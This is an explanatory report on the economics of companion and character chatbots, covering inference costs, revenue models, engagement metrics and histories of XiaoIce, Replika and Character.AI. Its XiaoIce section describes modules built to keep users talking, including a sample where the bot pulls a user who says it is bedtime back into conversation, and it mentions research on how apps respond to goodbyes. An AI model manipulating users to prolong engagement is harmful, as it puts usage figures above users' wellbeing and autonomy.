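# Companion and character chatbots as a business: engagement incentives and the retreat from general AI goals

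## How companion chatbots work and how they are paid for

A companion chatbot is built around a persistent persona and a continuing relationship with the user. The similar character chatbot plays a fictional, historical or user-made figure, mainly for role-play and stories. People confide in these programs, flirt with them or act out plots with them, and their makers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. The number of active companion apps has grown quickly, and *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. Consumer spending is still small. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that consumers had spent $221 million on such apps by July 2025, or about a dollar for each of roughly 220 million downloads, and that the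 top tenth of the apps took 89% of the revenue.

### From language model to character

Every current companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It writes one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. The same model can draft a contract or play a pirate, depending on the text that comes before, so the cheapest way to make a character is to describe it in that text.

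*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes what the model behind Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger receives before each reply: the system prompt (the company's standing rules), the character's instructions and the conversation so far, all joined into one text. The model then writes the character's next line. When the user answers, the software adds the new lines to the end and sends the whole text through again. Nothing inside the model changes between messages, so the character persists only because the software keeps the text and resends it. The text that defines a character can be short. The companion app Kindroid gives users up to 2,500 characters (about a page) for the personality, 750 for a greeting and 1,000 for "key memories", according to the affiliate site AI Girlfriend App Guide's *Kindroid Review* (2026).

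A long relationship soon produces more text than a model can take in at once. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, compares this context window to short-term memory. Long-term memory is stored outside the model, in a database. The software searches it for entries relevant to the user's latest message and adds them to the input, so a companion that asks about the user's dog is using a note the software has just looked up. Character.AI, the largest character platform, has a similar tool for fiction called Lorebook, which lets character creators attach locations, backstories and world history to their characters. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* dates Lorebook to a 2026 beta.

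Further training changes the model itself. Developers can train it on more books to add knowledge, fine-tune it on sample dialogues to improve its acting, or use reinforcement learning, which shifts it towards replies that earn high scores. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to rate replies. Choosing which replies the reward model rates highly is as much a business decision as a technical one. Meta used most of these methods on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public so that other companies can run and adapt it.

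Chen and colleagues point out that instructions have a large practical advantage over training because a new persona works at once. That is how Character.AI could host more than eighteen million user-made characters. But instructions, memories and history all use tokens, which cost money.

Inference cost, the computing cost of producing replies, rises with every message, unlike the cost of training a model. *Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) gives list prices from October 2026. Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon costs $2 and $10. An invented but plausible hour of chat might include 60 replies, each requiring the model to read 8,000 tokens and write 200. That hour would cost about 5 cents on Haiku and $1.08 on Argon. On both models, almost nine-tenths of the bill is for reading, mostly text the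 model has processed before. Companies can reduce that part by caching repeated text, and list prices may be above or below a provider's real costs, but the twentyfold gap explains why the choice of model matters so much to a business whose users chat for hours.

### Companions, characters and assistants

A general assistant, such as ChatGPT in its usual role, is meant to complete tasks. Nie and colleagues write that most assistants aim to act like an "omnipotent oracle", whereas social chat aims at engaging, human-like conversation. Companions and characters differ in emphasis. Most of a companion's value comes from the history between the user and one persona. Users of character chatbots may talk to a detective in the morning and a vampire at night, so a large catalog matters more than a long memory.

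Real products do not fit neatly into these categories. Rauh and colleagues set out to study apps that offer a single companion but found that most apps marketed as companions allow several characters. Of the five they examined, Replika allows one customizable partner, while HiWaifu and Linky run marketplaces of characters much like Character.AI's.

Lawmakers have also struggled to separate companions from assistants. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. New York's law covers only systems that also retain information across sessions and ask unprompted questions about emotions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader because it lacks those conditions.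 California's law exempts customer-service bots and some other tools, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that it might still cover ordinary virtual assistants.

Users can turn an assistant into a companion without anyone's permission. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and at first removed the older GPT-4o from the standard menu, users attached to the old model could experience the change as interfering in a relationship, according to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026). A month later, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into chatbots "acting as companions". Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* lists OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI among the seven recipients of the FTC's orders, along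 with the maker of Character.AI.

### Where the money comes from

Most apps let people chat for free and charge a flat monthly subscription for better models, longer memory or fewer limits. Character.AI's plan costs $9.99 a month and Kindroid's standard plan costs $13.99. Rijo cites research by the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that puts the share of users who subscribe below 5% across the category.

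**In-app currency and virtual items.** Some apps sell tokens that users spend in small amounts, as in a mobile game. Maoxiang, a companion app from TikTok's owner ByteDance, sells 100 units of "cat food" for one yuan (about 14 US cents) and charges for story chapters, on top of a monthly plan at 25 yuan; *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, mentions a user who spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation app, has two currencies. Coins buy food and gifts that raise a character's intimacy score, and Hearts open story chapters, according to 虎嗅网's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026). Users who make items for others to buy earn a commission. Currency can also pass computing costs on to the user. Kindroid charges credits for each short video, its most expensive output, so heavy demand for videos raises revenue as well as costs.

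**Advertising.** Advertisers usually pay per thousand showings. At $25 per thousand, a rate that Rijo uses for chatbot ads, showing a user four ads an hour brings in 10 cents an hour. Some companion apps place ads around the chat. HiWaifu, for example, plays a full-screen video each time the user opens a chat. Other companies now sell ad space inside the conversation. Companion apps may have trouble getting good prices because Deepsee.io treats them as a high risk for brands.

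**Web payments.** Apple and Google have traditionally kept 15 to 30% of digital purchases inside apps. A company that takes payment on its own website avoids that commission, but it must handle billing itself and persuade users to leave the app to pay. Firms that estimate app revenue from store data miss these web sales. Published estimates can omit other revenue too. The $22 million that 虎嗅网 reports for Maoxiang covers only purchases on Apple devices and excludes Android and advertising income.

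### How companies measure engagement

Engagement means how much people use a product. The most common headline figure is monthly active users, the number of different people who use the product at least once in a month. Someone who sends one message counts the same as someone who chats for four hours a day, so companies also track messages, sessions, session length and minutes per day. Maoxiang's users average 14.8 minutes a day, which would be a little over seven hours a month for someone who used the app daily.

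The heaviest users cost the most in computing, but averages don't show how much time they spend. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* therefore required companies to report the 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes per day as well as the median. It also required them to disclose any link they had drawn between engagement figures and revenue.

Retention is the share of new users who are still using the product after a set number of days, often 1, 7 or 30. Churn is the share who leave. Long sessions do not guarantee good retention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes companion apps whose session lengths rival those of games but whose long-run churn is high.

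To see whether a change raises any of these numbers, companies run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare what they do. Meta reports two results from tests of its character models. "Engagement breadth" is the average share of periods in the test week, such as days, in which a user was active, including users who were never active. "Engagement depth" is the average total use among users who were active at least once. A new model that attracts many casual users may raise breadth but lower depth, even though nobody is chatting less than before.

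### A simple model of profit per user

Leave aside salaries, marketing and the cost of training. A company's monthly profit on one user is then

profit = S + (A × h) − (C × h)

where S is subscription income after any store commission, A is advertising income per hour, C is inference cost per hour and h is the number of hours the user chats. The table applies this to six users. All the figures are invented: a $10 subscription, inference at 10 cents an hour, and advertising that earns either 15 or 6 cents an hour.

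| User | Hours | Subscription | Advertising | Inference | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Subscriber | 30 | $10.00 | $0 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| Heavy subscriber | 120 | $10.00 | $0 | $12.00 | −$2.00 |
| Free user, no ads | 30 | $0 | $0 | $3.00 | −$3.00 |
| Free user, ads at 15 cents | 30 | $0 | $4.50 | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Heavy free user, ads at 15 cents | 120 | $0 | $18.00 | $12.00 | $6.00 |
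| Heavy free user, ads at 6 cents | 120 | $0 | $7.20 | $12.00 | −$4.80 |

Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of use costs the company money and brings in no extra revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected. By this arithmetic, the ideal customer pays every month and rarely logs in.

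But S may itself depend on h, because people who chat more may be more likely to subscribe or renew. Suppose that a new subscriber stays for five months and costs $3 a month to serve, which makes the subscription worth $35 after inference. An extra hour of chat with a free user, which costs 10 cents, then pays for itself if it raises the chance of subscribing by about 0.3 of a percentage point. That is a small increase, so a subscription company has a reason to want engagement, up to the point where more chat no longer makes people more likely to pay. Free users who will never pay still only lose the company money. Kindroid ended its free tier in October 2026 and now gives newcomers a one-time preview of about 50 messages.

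Advertising can make an extra hour of use profitable. If advertising revenue per hour (A) is larger than the cost of providing that hour (C), each additional hour makes money even if the user never subscribes, and the heaviest users become the most valuable. If A is smaller than C, more engagement and growth deepen the loss. In-app currency falls between subscriptions and advertising, because spending may rise with hours but does not have to. Character.AI's advertising income rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), but the company still went bankrupt, so looking at revenue alone can be misleading.

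The equation treats its terms as independent, but raising A can lower both h and S because ads annoy people and may drive them away. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models the choice of how many ads to show in AI search and chat services, and finds that competition pushes a company towards fewer ads, since users can leave. Ads can also support subscriptions. In the model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), advertising makes the middle-priced plans worse, so the company can charge more for an ad-free plan without improving it.

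Economists studied the incentive to make services addictive before companion apps became a large market. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) defines an addictive service as one that gives people less benefit from joining but makes them want to spend more time on it once they have joined. In its model, platforms that earn money from attention may choose to make their services addictive, while platforms that charge a price unrelated to attention set addictiveness to zero. This result does not show that subscriptions remove the incentive for companion apps, because the model assumes that people decide whether to join before any habit forms. A companion app's free users decide whether to pay after weeks of conversation, and subscribers decide again every month.

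*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) makes a claim common in research on companions. It argues that because the apps typically make money from engagement, their makers have an incentive to include features that trigger a user's urge to look after the companion. This follows directly for an app with profitable ads. For a subscription app, it follows only if such features attract or retain paying customers, which experiments can test.

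The investors who backed these companies hoped for more than a profitable chat app. When the venture capital firm a16z announced its investment in Character.AI in 2023, it promised consumers "deeply personalized, superintelligent AI companions" and praised a product that "captures and holds the consumer's attention". Superintelligence means AI more capable than general AI, which is AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The firm treated building superintelligence and holding attention as parts of one plan, but it is far from obvious that they belong together. How do the incentives in the profit equation affect the way companies train their chatbots and design the apps around them? And does a company that set out to build general AI keep working on it once its revenue comes from conversation?

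## XiaoIce and Replika: the first companion businesses, 2014 to 2023

Developers set out to maximize engagement years before companion chatbots ran on large language models. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014, and within 72 hours users had added it to 1.5 million group chats. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe XiaoIce as an AI companion with which people form long-term emotional connections. They gave it the persona of a reliable, affectionate and funny 18-year-old girl. They had analyzed the conversations of millions of people and found that most of those who avoided swearing, bullying and inappropriate requests were young women.

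### Conversation-turns per session

The developer of a task assistant can check whether it completed the task, but small talk has no such test. Zhou and colleagues instead proposed measuring conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges between a user and the chatbot in one sitting. They treated a higher CPS as better and measured success by both CPS and the number of active users.

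A chatbot can prolong a conversation without being worth talking to. If it keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", the user may spend several more turns explaining. The developers therefore averaged CPS over millions of users and one to six months. In the long run, people would tire of a bland bot and stop coming back, which would lower both CPS and user numbers. Useful features would raise both over time. Someone who asks for the weather and gets it leaves sooner, but may come to trust XiaoIce and talk to it more later.

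The six-month average guards well against tricks that bore users, but poorly against compulsive use, because someone who chats compulsively every night raises it as much as someone who is better off for the company. It also covers only active users, so people who give up on the chatbot no longer lower it. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that other information systems treat turns per session as a short-term signal and measure long-term engagement by sessions per user, which shows whether people return.

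XiaoIce's makers treated long conversations as evidence that it benefited users. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) lists a session in China that lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. It argues that high conversation-turns per session (CPS) and sessions like this one "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives". Zhou and colleagues were more worried, warning that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality could give people unrealistic expectations and that some might become addicted. They set a 30-minute timeout on sessions to force breaks, and XiaoIce could suggest that a user go to bed if they tried to start a long conversation at 2 a.m.

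### How XiaoIce kept conversations going

XiaoIce's developers formally modeled chat as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices. At each turn, the chatbot observes the state of the conversation, picks an action and receives a reward based on the user's response. A top-level policy chooses a skill, such as casual chat or song recommendation, and a lower-level policy chooses the reply. The best policies are those that maximize expected conversation-turns per session (CPS).

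In practice nobody trained the whole system this way. XiaoIce was a collection of modules, some of them learned and many written by hand, which the team improved by trial and error. It ran A/B tests and commonly compared CPS and user numbers. Several modules had the explicit job of preventing a conversation from ending:

- **The topic manager** looked for signs of boredom, such as "OK", "I see" and "go on", and then proposed a new subject that the user was likely to enjoy. In a month-long test it raised the CPS of ordinary chat by 0.5.
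- **The reply ranker** chose among candidate replies, most of which came from a database of past conversations. Its training examples carried scores of 0 for a reply likely to end the conversation, 1 for one likely to keep it going and 2 for an empathetic one likely to drive it forward. For a user with a stomach ache, "Have you been drinking hot water?" scored 1. An invitation to come and talk to XiaoIce as a distraction scored 2.
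- **The image commenter** replied to photos. The developers scored its training examples automatically, by how often users had followed up on a comment, and the feature doubled CPS in conversations that contained images. This was an early relative of the reward models that later companies trained on engagement.

One sample conversation illustrates the topic manager. A user calls the chat boring and says it is bedtime, then asks one more question about XiaoIce's favorite singer. XiaoIce brings up one of the singer's songs and offers to send it, and the user eventually accepts a reminder to buy concert tickets. Researchers later studied how newer apps respond when users say goodbye.

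Zhou and colleagues report these figures for six generations of the system:

| Launch | Average CPS | Users |
|---|---:|---:|
| May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

For comparison, they give a CPS of 1 to 3 for digital assistants and, from their own user study, 9 for conversations between humans. Almost all of the rise came before August 2016, and before the team added neural networks that could write new replies. They credit later work on empathy with keeping CPS at 23 while XiaoIce gained many task skills that shorten conversations. In the user counts, "active" means subscribed, and *From Eliza to XiaoIce* put the number of unique users at only a little over 100 million in January 2018.

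### What became of XiaoIce

All this conversation brought in little money. XiaoIce supplied the technology for more than 60,000 accounts belonging to other organizations, including customer-service bots. Its Japanese version, Rinna, could send grocery coupons when a conversation suggested the user might want them, and Zhou and colleagues report that far more people acted on these than on ordinary coupon or ad campaigns. Li Di, who ran the business, told KrASIA in 2020 that it had passed 100 million yuan in commercial revenue without its own sales team. That is about $14.6 million, or roughly two cents for each of its 660 million subscribed users.

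Microsoft spun XiaoIce off in July 2020. Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) reported that the move would cut the staff by two-thirds and leave Microsoft with a small share. Microsoft licensed the technology to the new company, according to Synced's *Popular Microsoft Chatbot XiaoIce Gains Independence as a New Company* (2020). Harry Shum became chairman and Li Di chief executive; both co-wrote the 2018 paper. GeekWire reported that Microsoft said it wanted to speed up local innovation. In January 2024, Li conceded in TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di* that chatbots were no longer what interested users most.

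The 2018 paper listed human-level intelligence among its future challenges, but the business was selling customer-service bots and coupons when Microsoft spun it off.

### Replika: from memorial to subscription

Replika came from Luka, Eugenia Kuyda's small San Francisco startup, whose early chatbots did things like recommend restaurants. According to TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), Kuyda arrived at the startup program Y Combinator in 2014 with $3,000 to $4,000 and no product. *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (Rödder, 2026) recounts that her best friend died in a car accident in 2015 and that she started coding a chatbot to replace him. She built it from the old text messages of the friend, Roman Mazurenko. Luka then turned the idea into an app in which each user raises a companion of their own, and Time.Graphics'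 *Birth of Replika* dates the launch to March 2017.

Basic conversation on Replika was free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists the prices for everything else as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. A lifetime plan cost about as much as 15 monthly payments. Luka, Replika's developer, received that money upfront but had to keep paying for inference for as long as the customer continued to chat.

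Subscribers could choose whether their Replika was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. They also got voice calls and virtual reality, and could pay extra to change the companion's looks and personality. Roughly half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. The subscription included erotic role-play, including flirting and sexting. Luka therefore let users form attachments through free conversations and charged for the intimacy some of them wanted.

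Luka also let users mark a message with reactions such as "love", "funny" or "meaningless" and rate a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. The company told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it used these ratings, with snippets of the surrounding chat, to improve its language model, and that it did not use conversations for advertising. The Garante's formal decision on Replika, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), records both statements. Ratings measure approval of a reply, which is closer to what a user wants than a count of turns, though a flattering reply can also score well.

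### February 2023

Italy's data protection authority, usually called the Garante, caused a crisis for Replika. On February 2, 2023, after press reports and its own preliminary checks, it ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Luka officially barred minors but had no system for checking ages, and the Garante found that the chatbot gave replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people. Luka had 20 days to respond or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

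Luka blocked the app in Italy. It also removed erotic role-play everywhere, without warning users. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the order, although it covered only Italy. Companions that had reciprocated sexual messages the day before now answered them with "let's change the subject". Users wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection on Reddit and Discord, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. Even people on the free version, who had never had the feature, complained that their Replika's personality had changed.

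On March 24 Luka gave in and let users who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version of their companion, including the erotic role-play. Kuyda announced that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". A week later Luka assured the Garante that new users would not get sexual chat. In June it made a further concession, proposing for Italy a free version and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content. Luka argued that the payment card would serve as an extra age check, though this safeguard depended on users buying the paid version.

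The Garante suspended its order on June 22, 2023, on conditions that included an age gate and a waiting period to stop rejected minors from immediately entering a new birth date. The case continued, and on May 19, 2025, the Garante announced a €5 million fine. It found that in February 2023 Luka had identified no legal basis for its data processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not verify users' ages. It also found the newer age checks deficient and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model.

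Luka has appealed. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court had not yet published its reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether the ruling helps Luka's case.

### Measuring the loss

De Freitas and colleagues used the episode to study what they call identity discontinuity, the user's sense that a companion is no longer the same individual. They collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, and compared those from before February 3 with those from after.

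| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental-health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The researchers used software to sort the posts by tone and a word list to find those about mental health. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It did not rise over the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor the usual complaints about updates explain the jump. Two of the researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had classed as sad. In 60, the writers tied their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 they described losing it.

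The anger and the talk of refunds are hard to dispute. The mental-health result is weaker because it rests on 67 posts and a list of phrases, and people in distress may have been more likely to post. Reddit's Replika forums also attract the most devoted users, so the figures cannot show how many ordinary customers cared.

Experiments avoided some of these problems. The researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, and others that nothing had changed. Mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale in the first group and 8 in the second. When the company in the story let users go back to the original companion, mourning over the cold one fell to 39, still far above the level with no change. But the same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16 among people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because it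 made them suspect a hidden difference.

Updates that improve a companion can also upset users. Another 302 users each imagined no change, a companion with much better language skills, or one that could now talk to thousands of people and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Their mourning scores averaged 14, 21 and 40, respectively. Participants agreed that both updates made the companion more capable. They were reacting to a paragraph of text, and a real update might be easier or harder to bear, but their responses fit what happened on Reddit.

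A survey of 120 Replika users, which Kuyda helped to distribute, suggests how a companion differs from other software. Users expected losing their Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing their favorite app, but they expected to mourn their Replika more than anything else in the survey except a pet.

### What companies learned

Attachment is valuable to a subscription business because it gives people a reason to keep paying. In another survey of 101 Replika users, people with lifetime plans felt closer to their companions than those who paid by the month or year. This doesn't show which came first, since users who already felt close may have been more likely to buy lifetime plans. Either way, Luka's best customers had the most to lose from an update, and many had paid in advance for a companion the company could suddenly change.

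This makes it risky to replace an old model when a better or cheaper one arrives, as most software companies routinely do. According to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025), Kuyda said in August 2025 that swapping models on people in established relationships provokes a worse backlash than hardware upgrades do, and that Replika still ran a model from 2020 for users who refused to move. Keeping old models running costs money, but De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggests that it offers some protection. The problem has since spread well beyond Replika. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites an analysis of 30 disruptions across companion platforms, which found that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit rose immediately afterward.

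### Kuyda's aims and Replika in 2026

Kuyda describes Replika as an answer to loneliness. In her May 2025 interview with TBPN Digest, she said that one in three American adults report severe loneliness and argued that well-designed companions could redirect smartphone addiction towards genuine connection. Researchers have since tested parts of that claim. She has also defended the romantic side of the business. A few months after the crisis, Kahn (2023) reported her forecast in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, and a year later she told Fortune that such products are "built by women" and not only for men. She wants industry standards, not lawmakers, to guide apps like hers, but that position is harder to defend now that her company has been penalized for lacking an age check.

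By 2026 Kuyda had launched another startup, Wabi. *Replika*, an unsourced company profile from April 2026, reports 35 million users and about $24 million in 2024 revenue for the app. At the list price of $69.96, that revenue would equal about 343,000 annual subscriptions, or roughly one for every hundred users. The Italian fine, if it stands, would equal more than a fifth of that revenue.

Luka had no general AI program to abandon. The profile lists its total funding as $11 million, far too little to compete in training the largest models. Kuyda told TBPN Digest that closed models had proved unusable because their makers had trained them too heavily on human feedback, and that open models such as Meta's Llama had then made the product work.

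## Character.AI from general AI to entertainment, 2021 to 2025

Character.AI began with the goal of building general AI. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built chatbots at Google and left in 2021 to release one to the public. They started with chatbots that played friends and fictional characters because they thought this was the fastest route to "personalized superintelligence". By August 2025 both had been gone from the company for a year, and a new chief executive told Wired that it had given up the founders' goal.

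### Meena and LaMDA

De Freitas was working on YouTube around 2018 when he started a chatbot as a side project. He wanted it to imitate human conversation more closely than any earlier program. Google kept the project, Meena, to itself until 2020, when its researchers published a paper saying they had trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that Shazeer then joined the project, and that the team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Shazeer had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

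The two men asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to add it to Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives refused the public demonstration. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the chatbot, said that Google's leaders had also turned down a limited release of Meena because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

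Google had reasons to be careful. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and a similar episode could damage the reputation that Google's search advertising depended on. A Google spokesman told reporters that a research prototype was far from a product people could safely use every day. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the pair to stay but would not promise a release. They incorporated Character Technologies in November 2021. Shazeer later said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun".

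### Why friends came first

Shazeer gave the fullest account of the founders' reasoning in September 2023, in an interview with Sarah Wang, a partner at a16z, which had invested in the company (Shazeer and Wang, 2023, *Universally Accessible Intelligence*). He argued that language models kept improving as developers trained them with more computing power, and that nobody had seen the improvement stop. He concluded that the way forward was to spend $1 billion or $1 trillion on a model instead of $1 million, but that nobody would spend that much without first seeing "a massively valuable application". Shazeer thought coding looked very useful, but he chose dialogue, which he called the world's most popular pastime.

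Mistakes mattered less in dialogue than in medicine. A company launching an AI doctor has to be extremely careful about false information, which takes years, but a friend or a fictional character can make things up. "That's a feature," Shazeer said, and he asked what standard people hold a comic book to. Character.AI could therefore launch immediately and improve its technology as people used it, while companies in medicine waited for someone to fix the errors.

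He also thought a narrow product would misdirect the company, because developers who build for one purpose are tempted to write special rules that help with nothing else. People talk to a friend about everything, so in his view the only way to improve an AI friend was to make the underlying model smarter. "Our goal is to be an AGI company and a product-first company," he said. To be both, he thought, the company had to choose a product "that forces us to work on the right things", which for him included serving a model cheaply to an enormous number of people.

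According to Contrary Research, Character.AI's early chatbots included travel planners, language tutors and coding instructors. The company opened its public beta in September 2022, and users could soon talk to imitations of Donald Trump, Albert Einstein and Sherlock Holmes or create their own characters. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* reported hundreds of thousands of interactions in the first three weeks. The company might never have learned of this demand for characters if it had committed to a single use such as travel planning.

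Finally, users' conversations were valuable for training. Character.AI was a "full-stack" company, meaning it trained its own models as well as running the app, so it could feed users' reactions back into training. Wang centered the investment case on this in March 2023, describing "a magical data feedback loop" between engagement and the underlying model. Better models would bring more users, whose conversations and payments would support further improvements.

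Parts of this argument held up, but customers' tolerance for mistakes weakens the claim that the product forces a company to do the right research. That tolerance lets the company launch early, but it also means the company gains little by fixing errors. A company running a character platform has good reason to work on longer memory, better writing and cheaper computing, all of which are useful for general AI. It has much less reason to work on correct proofs or working programs, because few people will cancel their subscription over a character's mistakes in algebra.

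The feedback has a similar limit, since it records what people enjoyed. Shazeer told Fortune (2024) that "we should be able to turn good reactions into good writing". That seems plausible for writing, but whether users enjoy chatting with a vampire character is a poor guide to whether the model can reason about chemistry.

Shazeer expected most of the model's improvement to come from scale. When Wang asked about AI's grasp of other people's beliefs and desires, Shazeer said that making the model smarter would improve it. On this view, the product only has to pay for a bigger model, which will learn algebra even if the product doesn't teach it. The founders' plan then depends much more on how much money the characters bring in than on what people say to them.

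### What the money could buy

In 2023, a16z led a funding round that raised $150 million for Character.AI (Harry, 2023, *Spending $2M to Train a Single AI Model*) and valued the company at $1 billion. By August 2024, the company had raised a total of $193 million in venture capital, according to Tech Monitor.

The model that Character.AI was running in September 2023 had cost about $2 million in computing to train the year before. Shazeer thought the company could now repeat the work for $500,000. Even at the older price, $150 million would pay for 75 such models. But the company wanted to make far more expensive ones, and $150 million was less than a sixth of $1 billion, the lower of the two prices for a single model that Shazeer had mentioned to Wang.

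Character.AI also had to pay for every reply. Shazeer was optimistic about this cost and explained his calculation to Wang. He expected the world to have about 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips within a year, each able to do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Divided among 8 billion people, that is about 250 billion operations a second each. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce a token (a multiplication and an addition for each parameter), so the chips could generate about one word a second for every person on Earth. He estimated that an operation cost about 10<sup>-18</sup> dollars and concluded that talking to even the biggest models should cost far less than the value of the user's time.

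This may well be true, but Character.AI could collect subscription fees rather than the value of its users' time. Most users paid nothing, though Wang said in the same interview that people were spending an average of two hours a day on the platform, or 60 hours a month for someone who visits daily.

### Making a reply cheaper

Cutting inference costs was therefore as important to the business as improving the characters, and Character.AI was very good at it. Park's *Character.AI* (2024) reproduces a June 2024 technical post in which the company reported that it was handling more than 20,000 requests a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, and had cut its serving costs by a factor of 33 since late 2022.

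The most important savings came from memory. When a Transformer reads a token, each of its layers computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that later tokens use to look back at it. The software stores them in a cache so that it does not have to compute them again for every new word. A long conversation needs a large cache, and a chip with limited memory can then serve only a few conversations at once. The size of the cache is roughly

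cache = 2 × layers × heads × width × tokens × bytes

where the 2 stands for the key and the value, "heads" is the number of separate sets of keys and values in a layer, "width" is the length of each list, and "bytes" is the space each number takes up. Character.AI reduced almost every term:

- **Heads.** In multi-query attention, which Shazeer had published in 2019 while at Google, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. This made the cache eight times smaller than the method used in most open-source models.
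- **Tokens.** Only one layer in six looked back over the whole conversation. The others saw the last 1,024 tokens. In a conversation of 8,000 tokens, an average layer then stores about 2,200, and the saving grows as the conversation gets longer.
- **Layers.** Neighboring layers shared a cache, which cut its size by another factor of two to three.
- **Bytes.** The company stored each number as an 8-bit integer, which takes half the space of the usual 16-bit format.

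The first three changes together shrank the cache more than twentyfold, and the company reported no loss of quality.

Because the cache was small, Character.AI could also save computation by keeping it between messages. The average message had 180 earlier messages behind it, and reprocessing them all for each reply would have been too expensive. While the user was typing, the company moved the cached keys and values from the AI chip to the server's ordinary memory. It labeled each stretch of conversation with a hash, a short code computed from the text. When the next message arrived, the software sent it to the same server, found the longest matching stretch and processed only the new text. This also worked when a user had changed the last few lines. The company reported a 95% cache rate.

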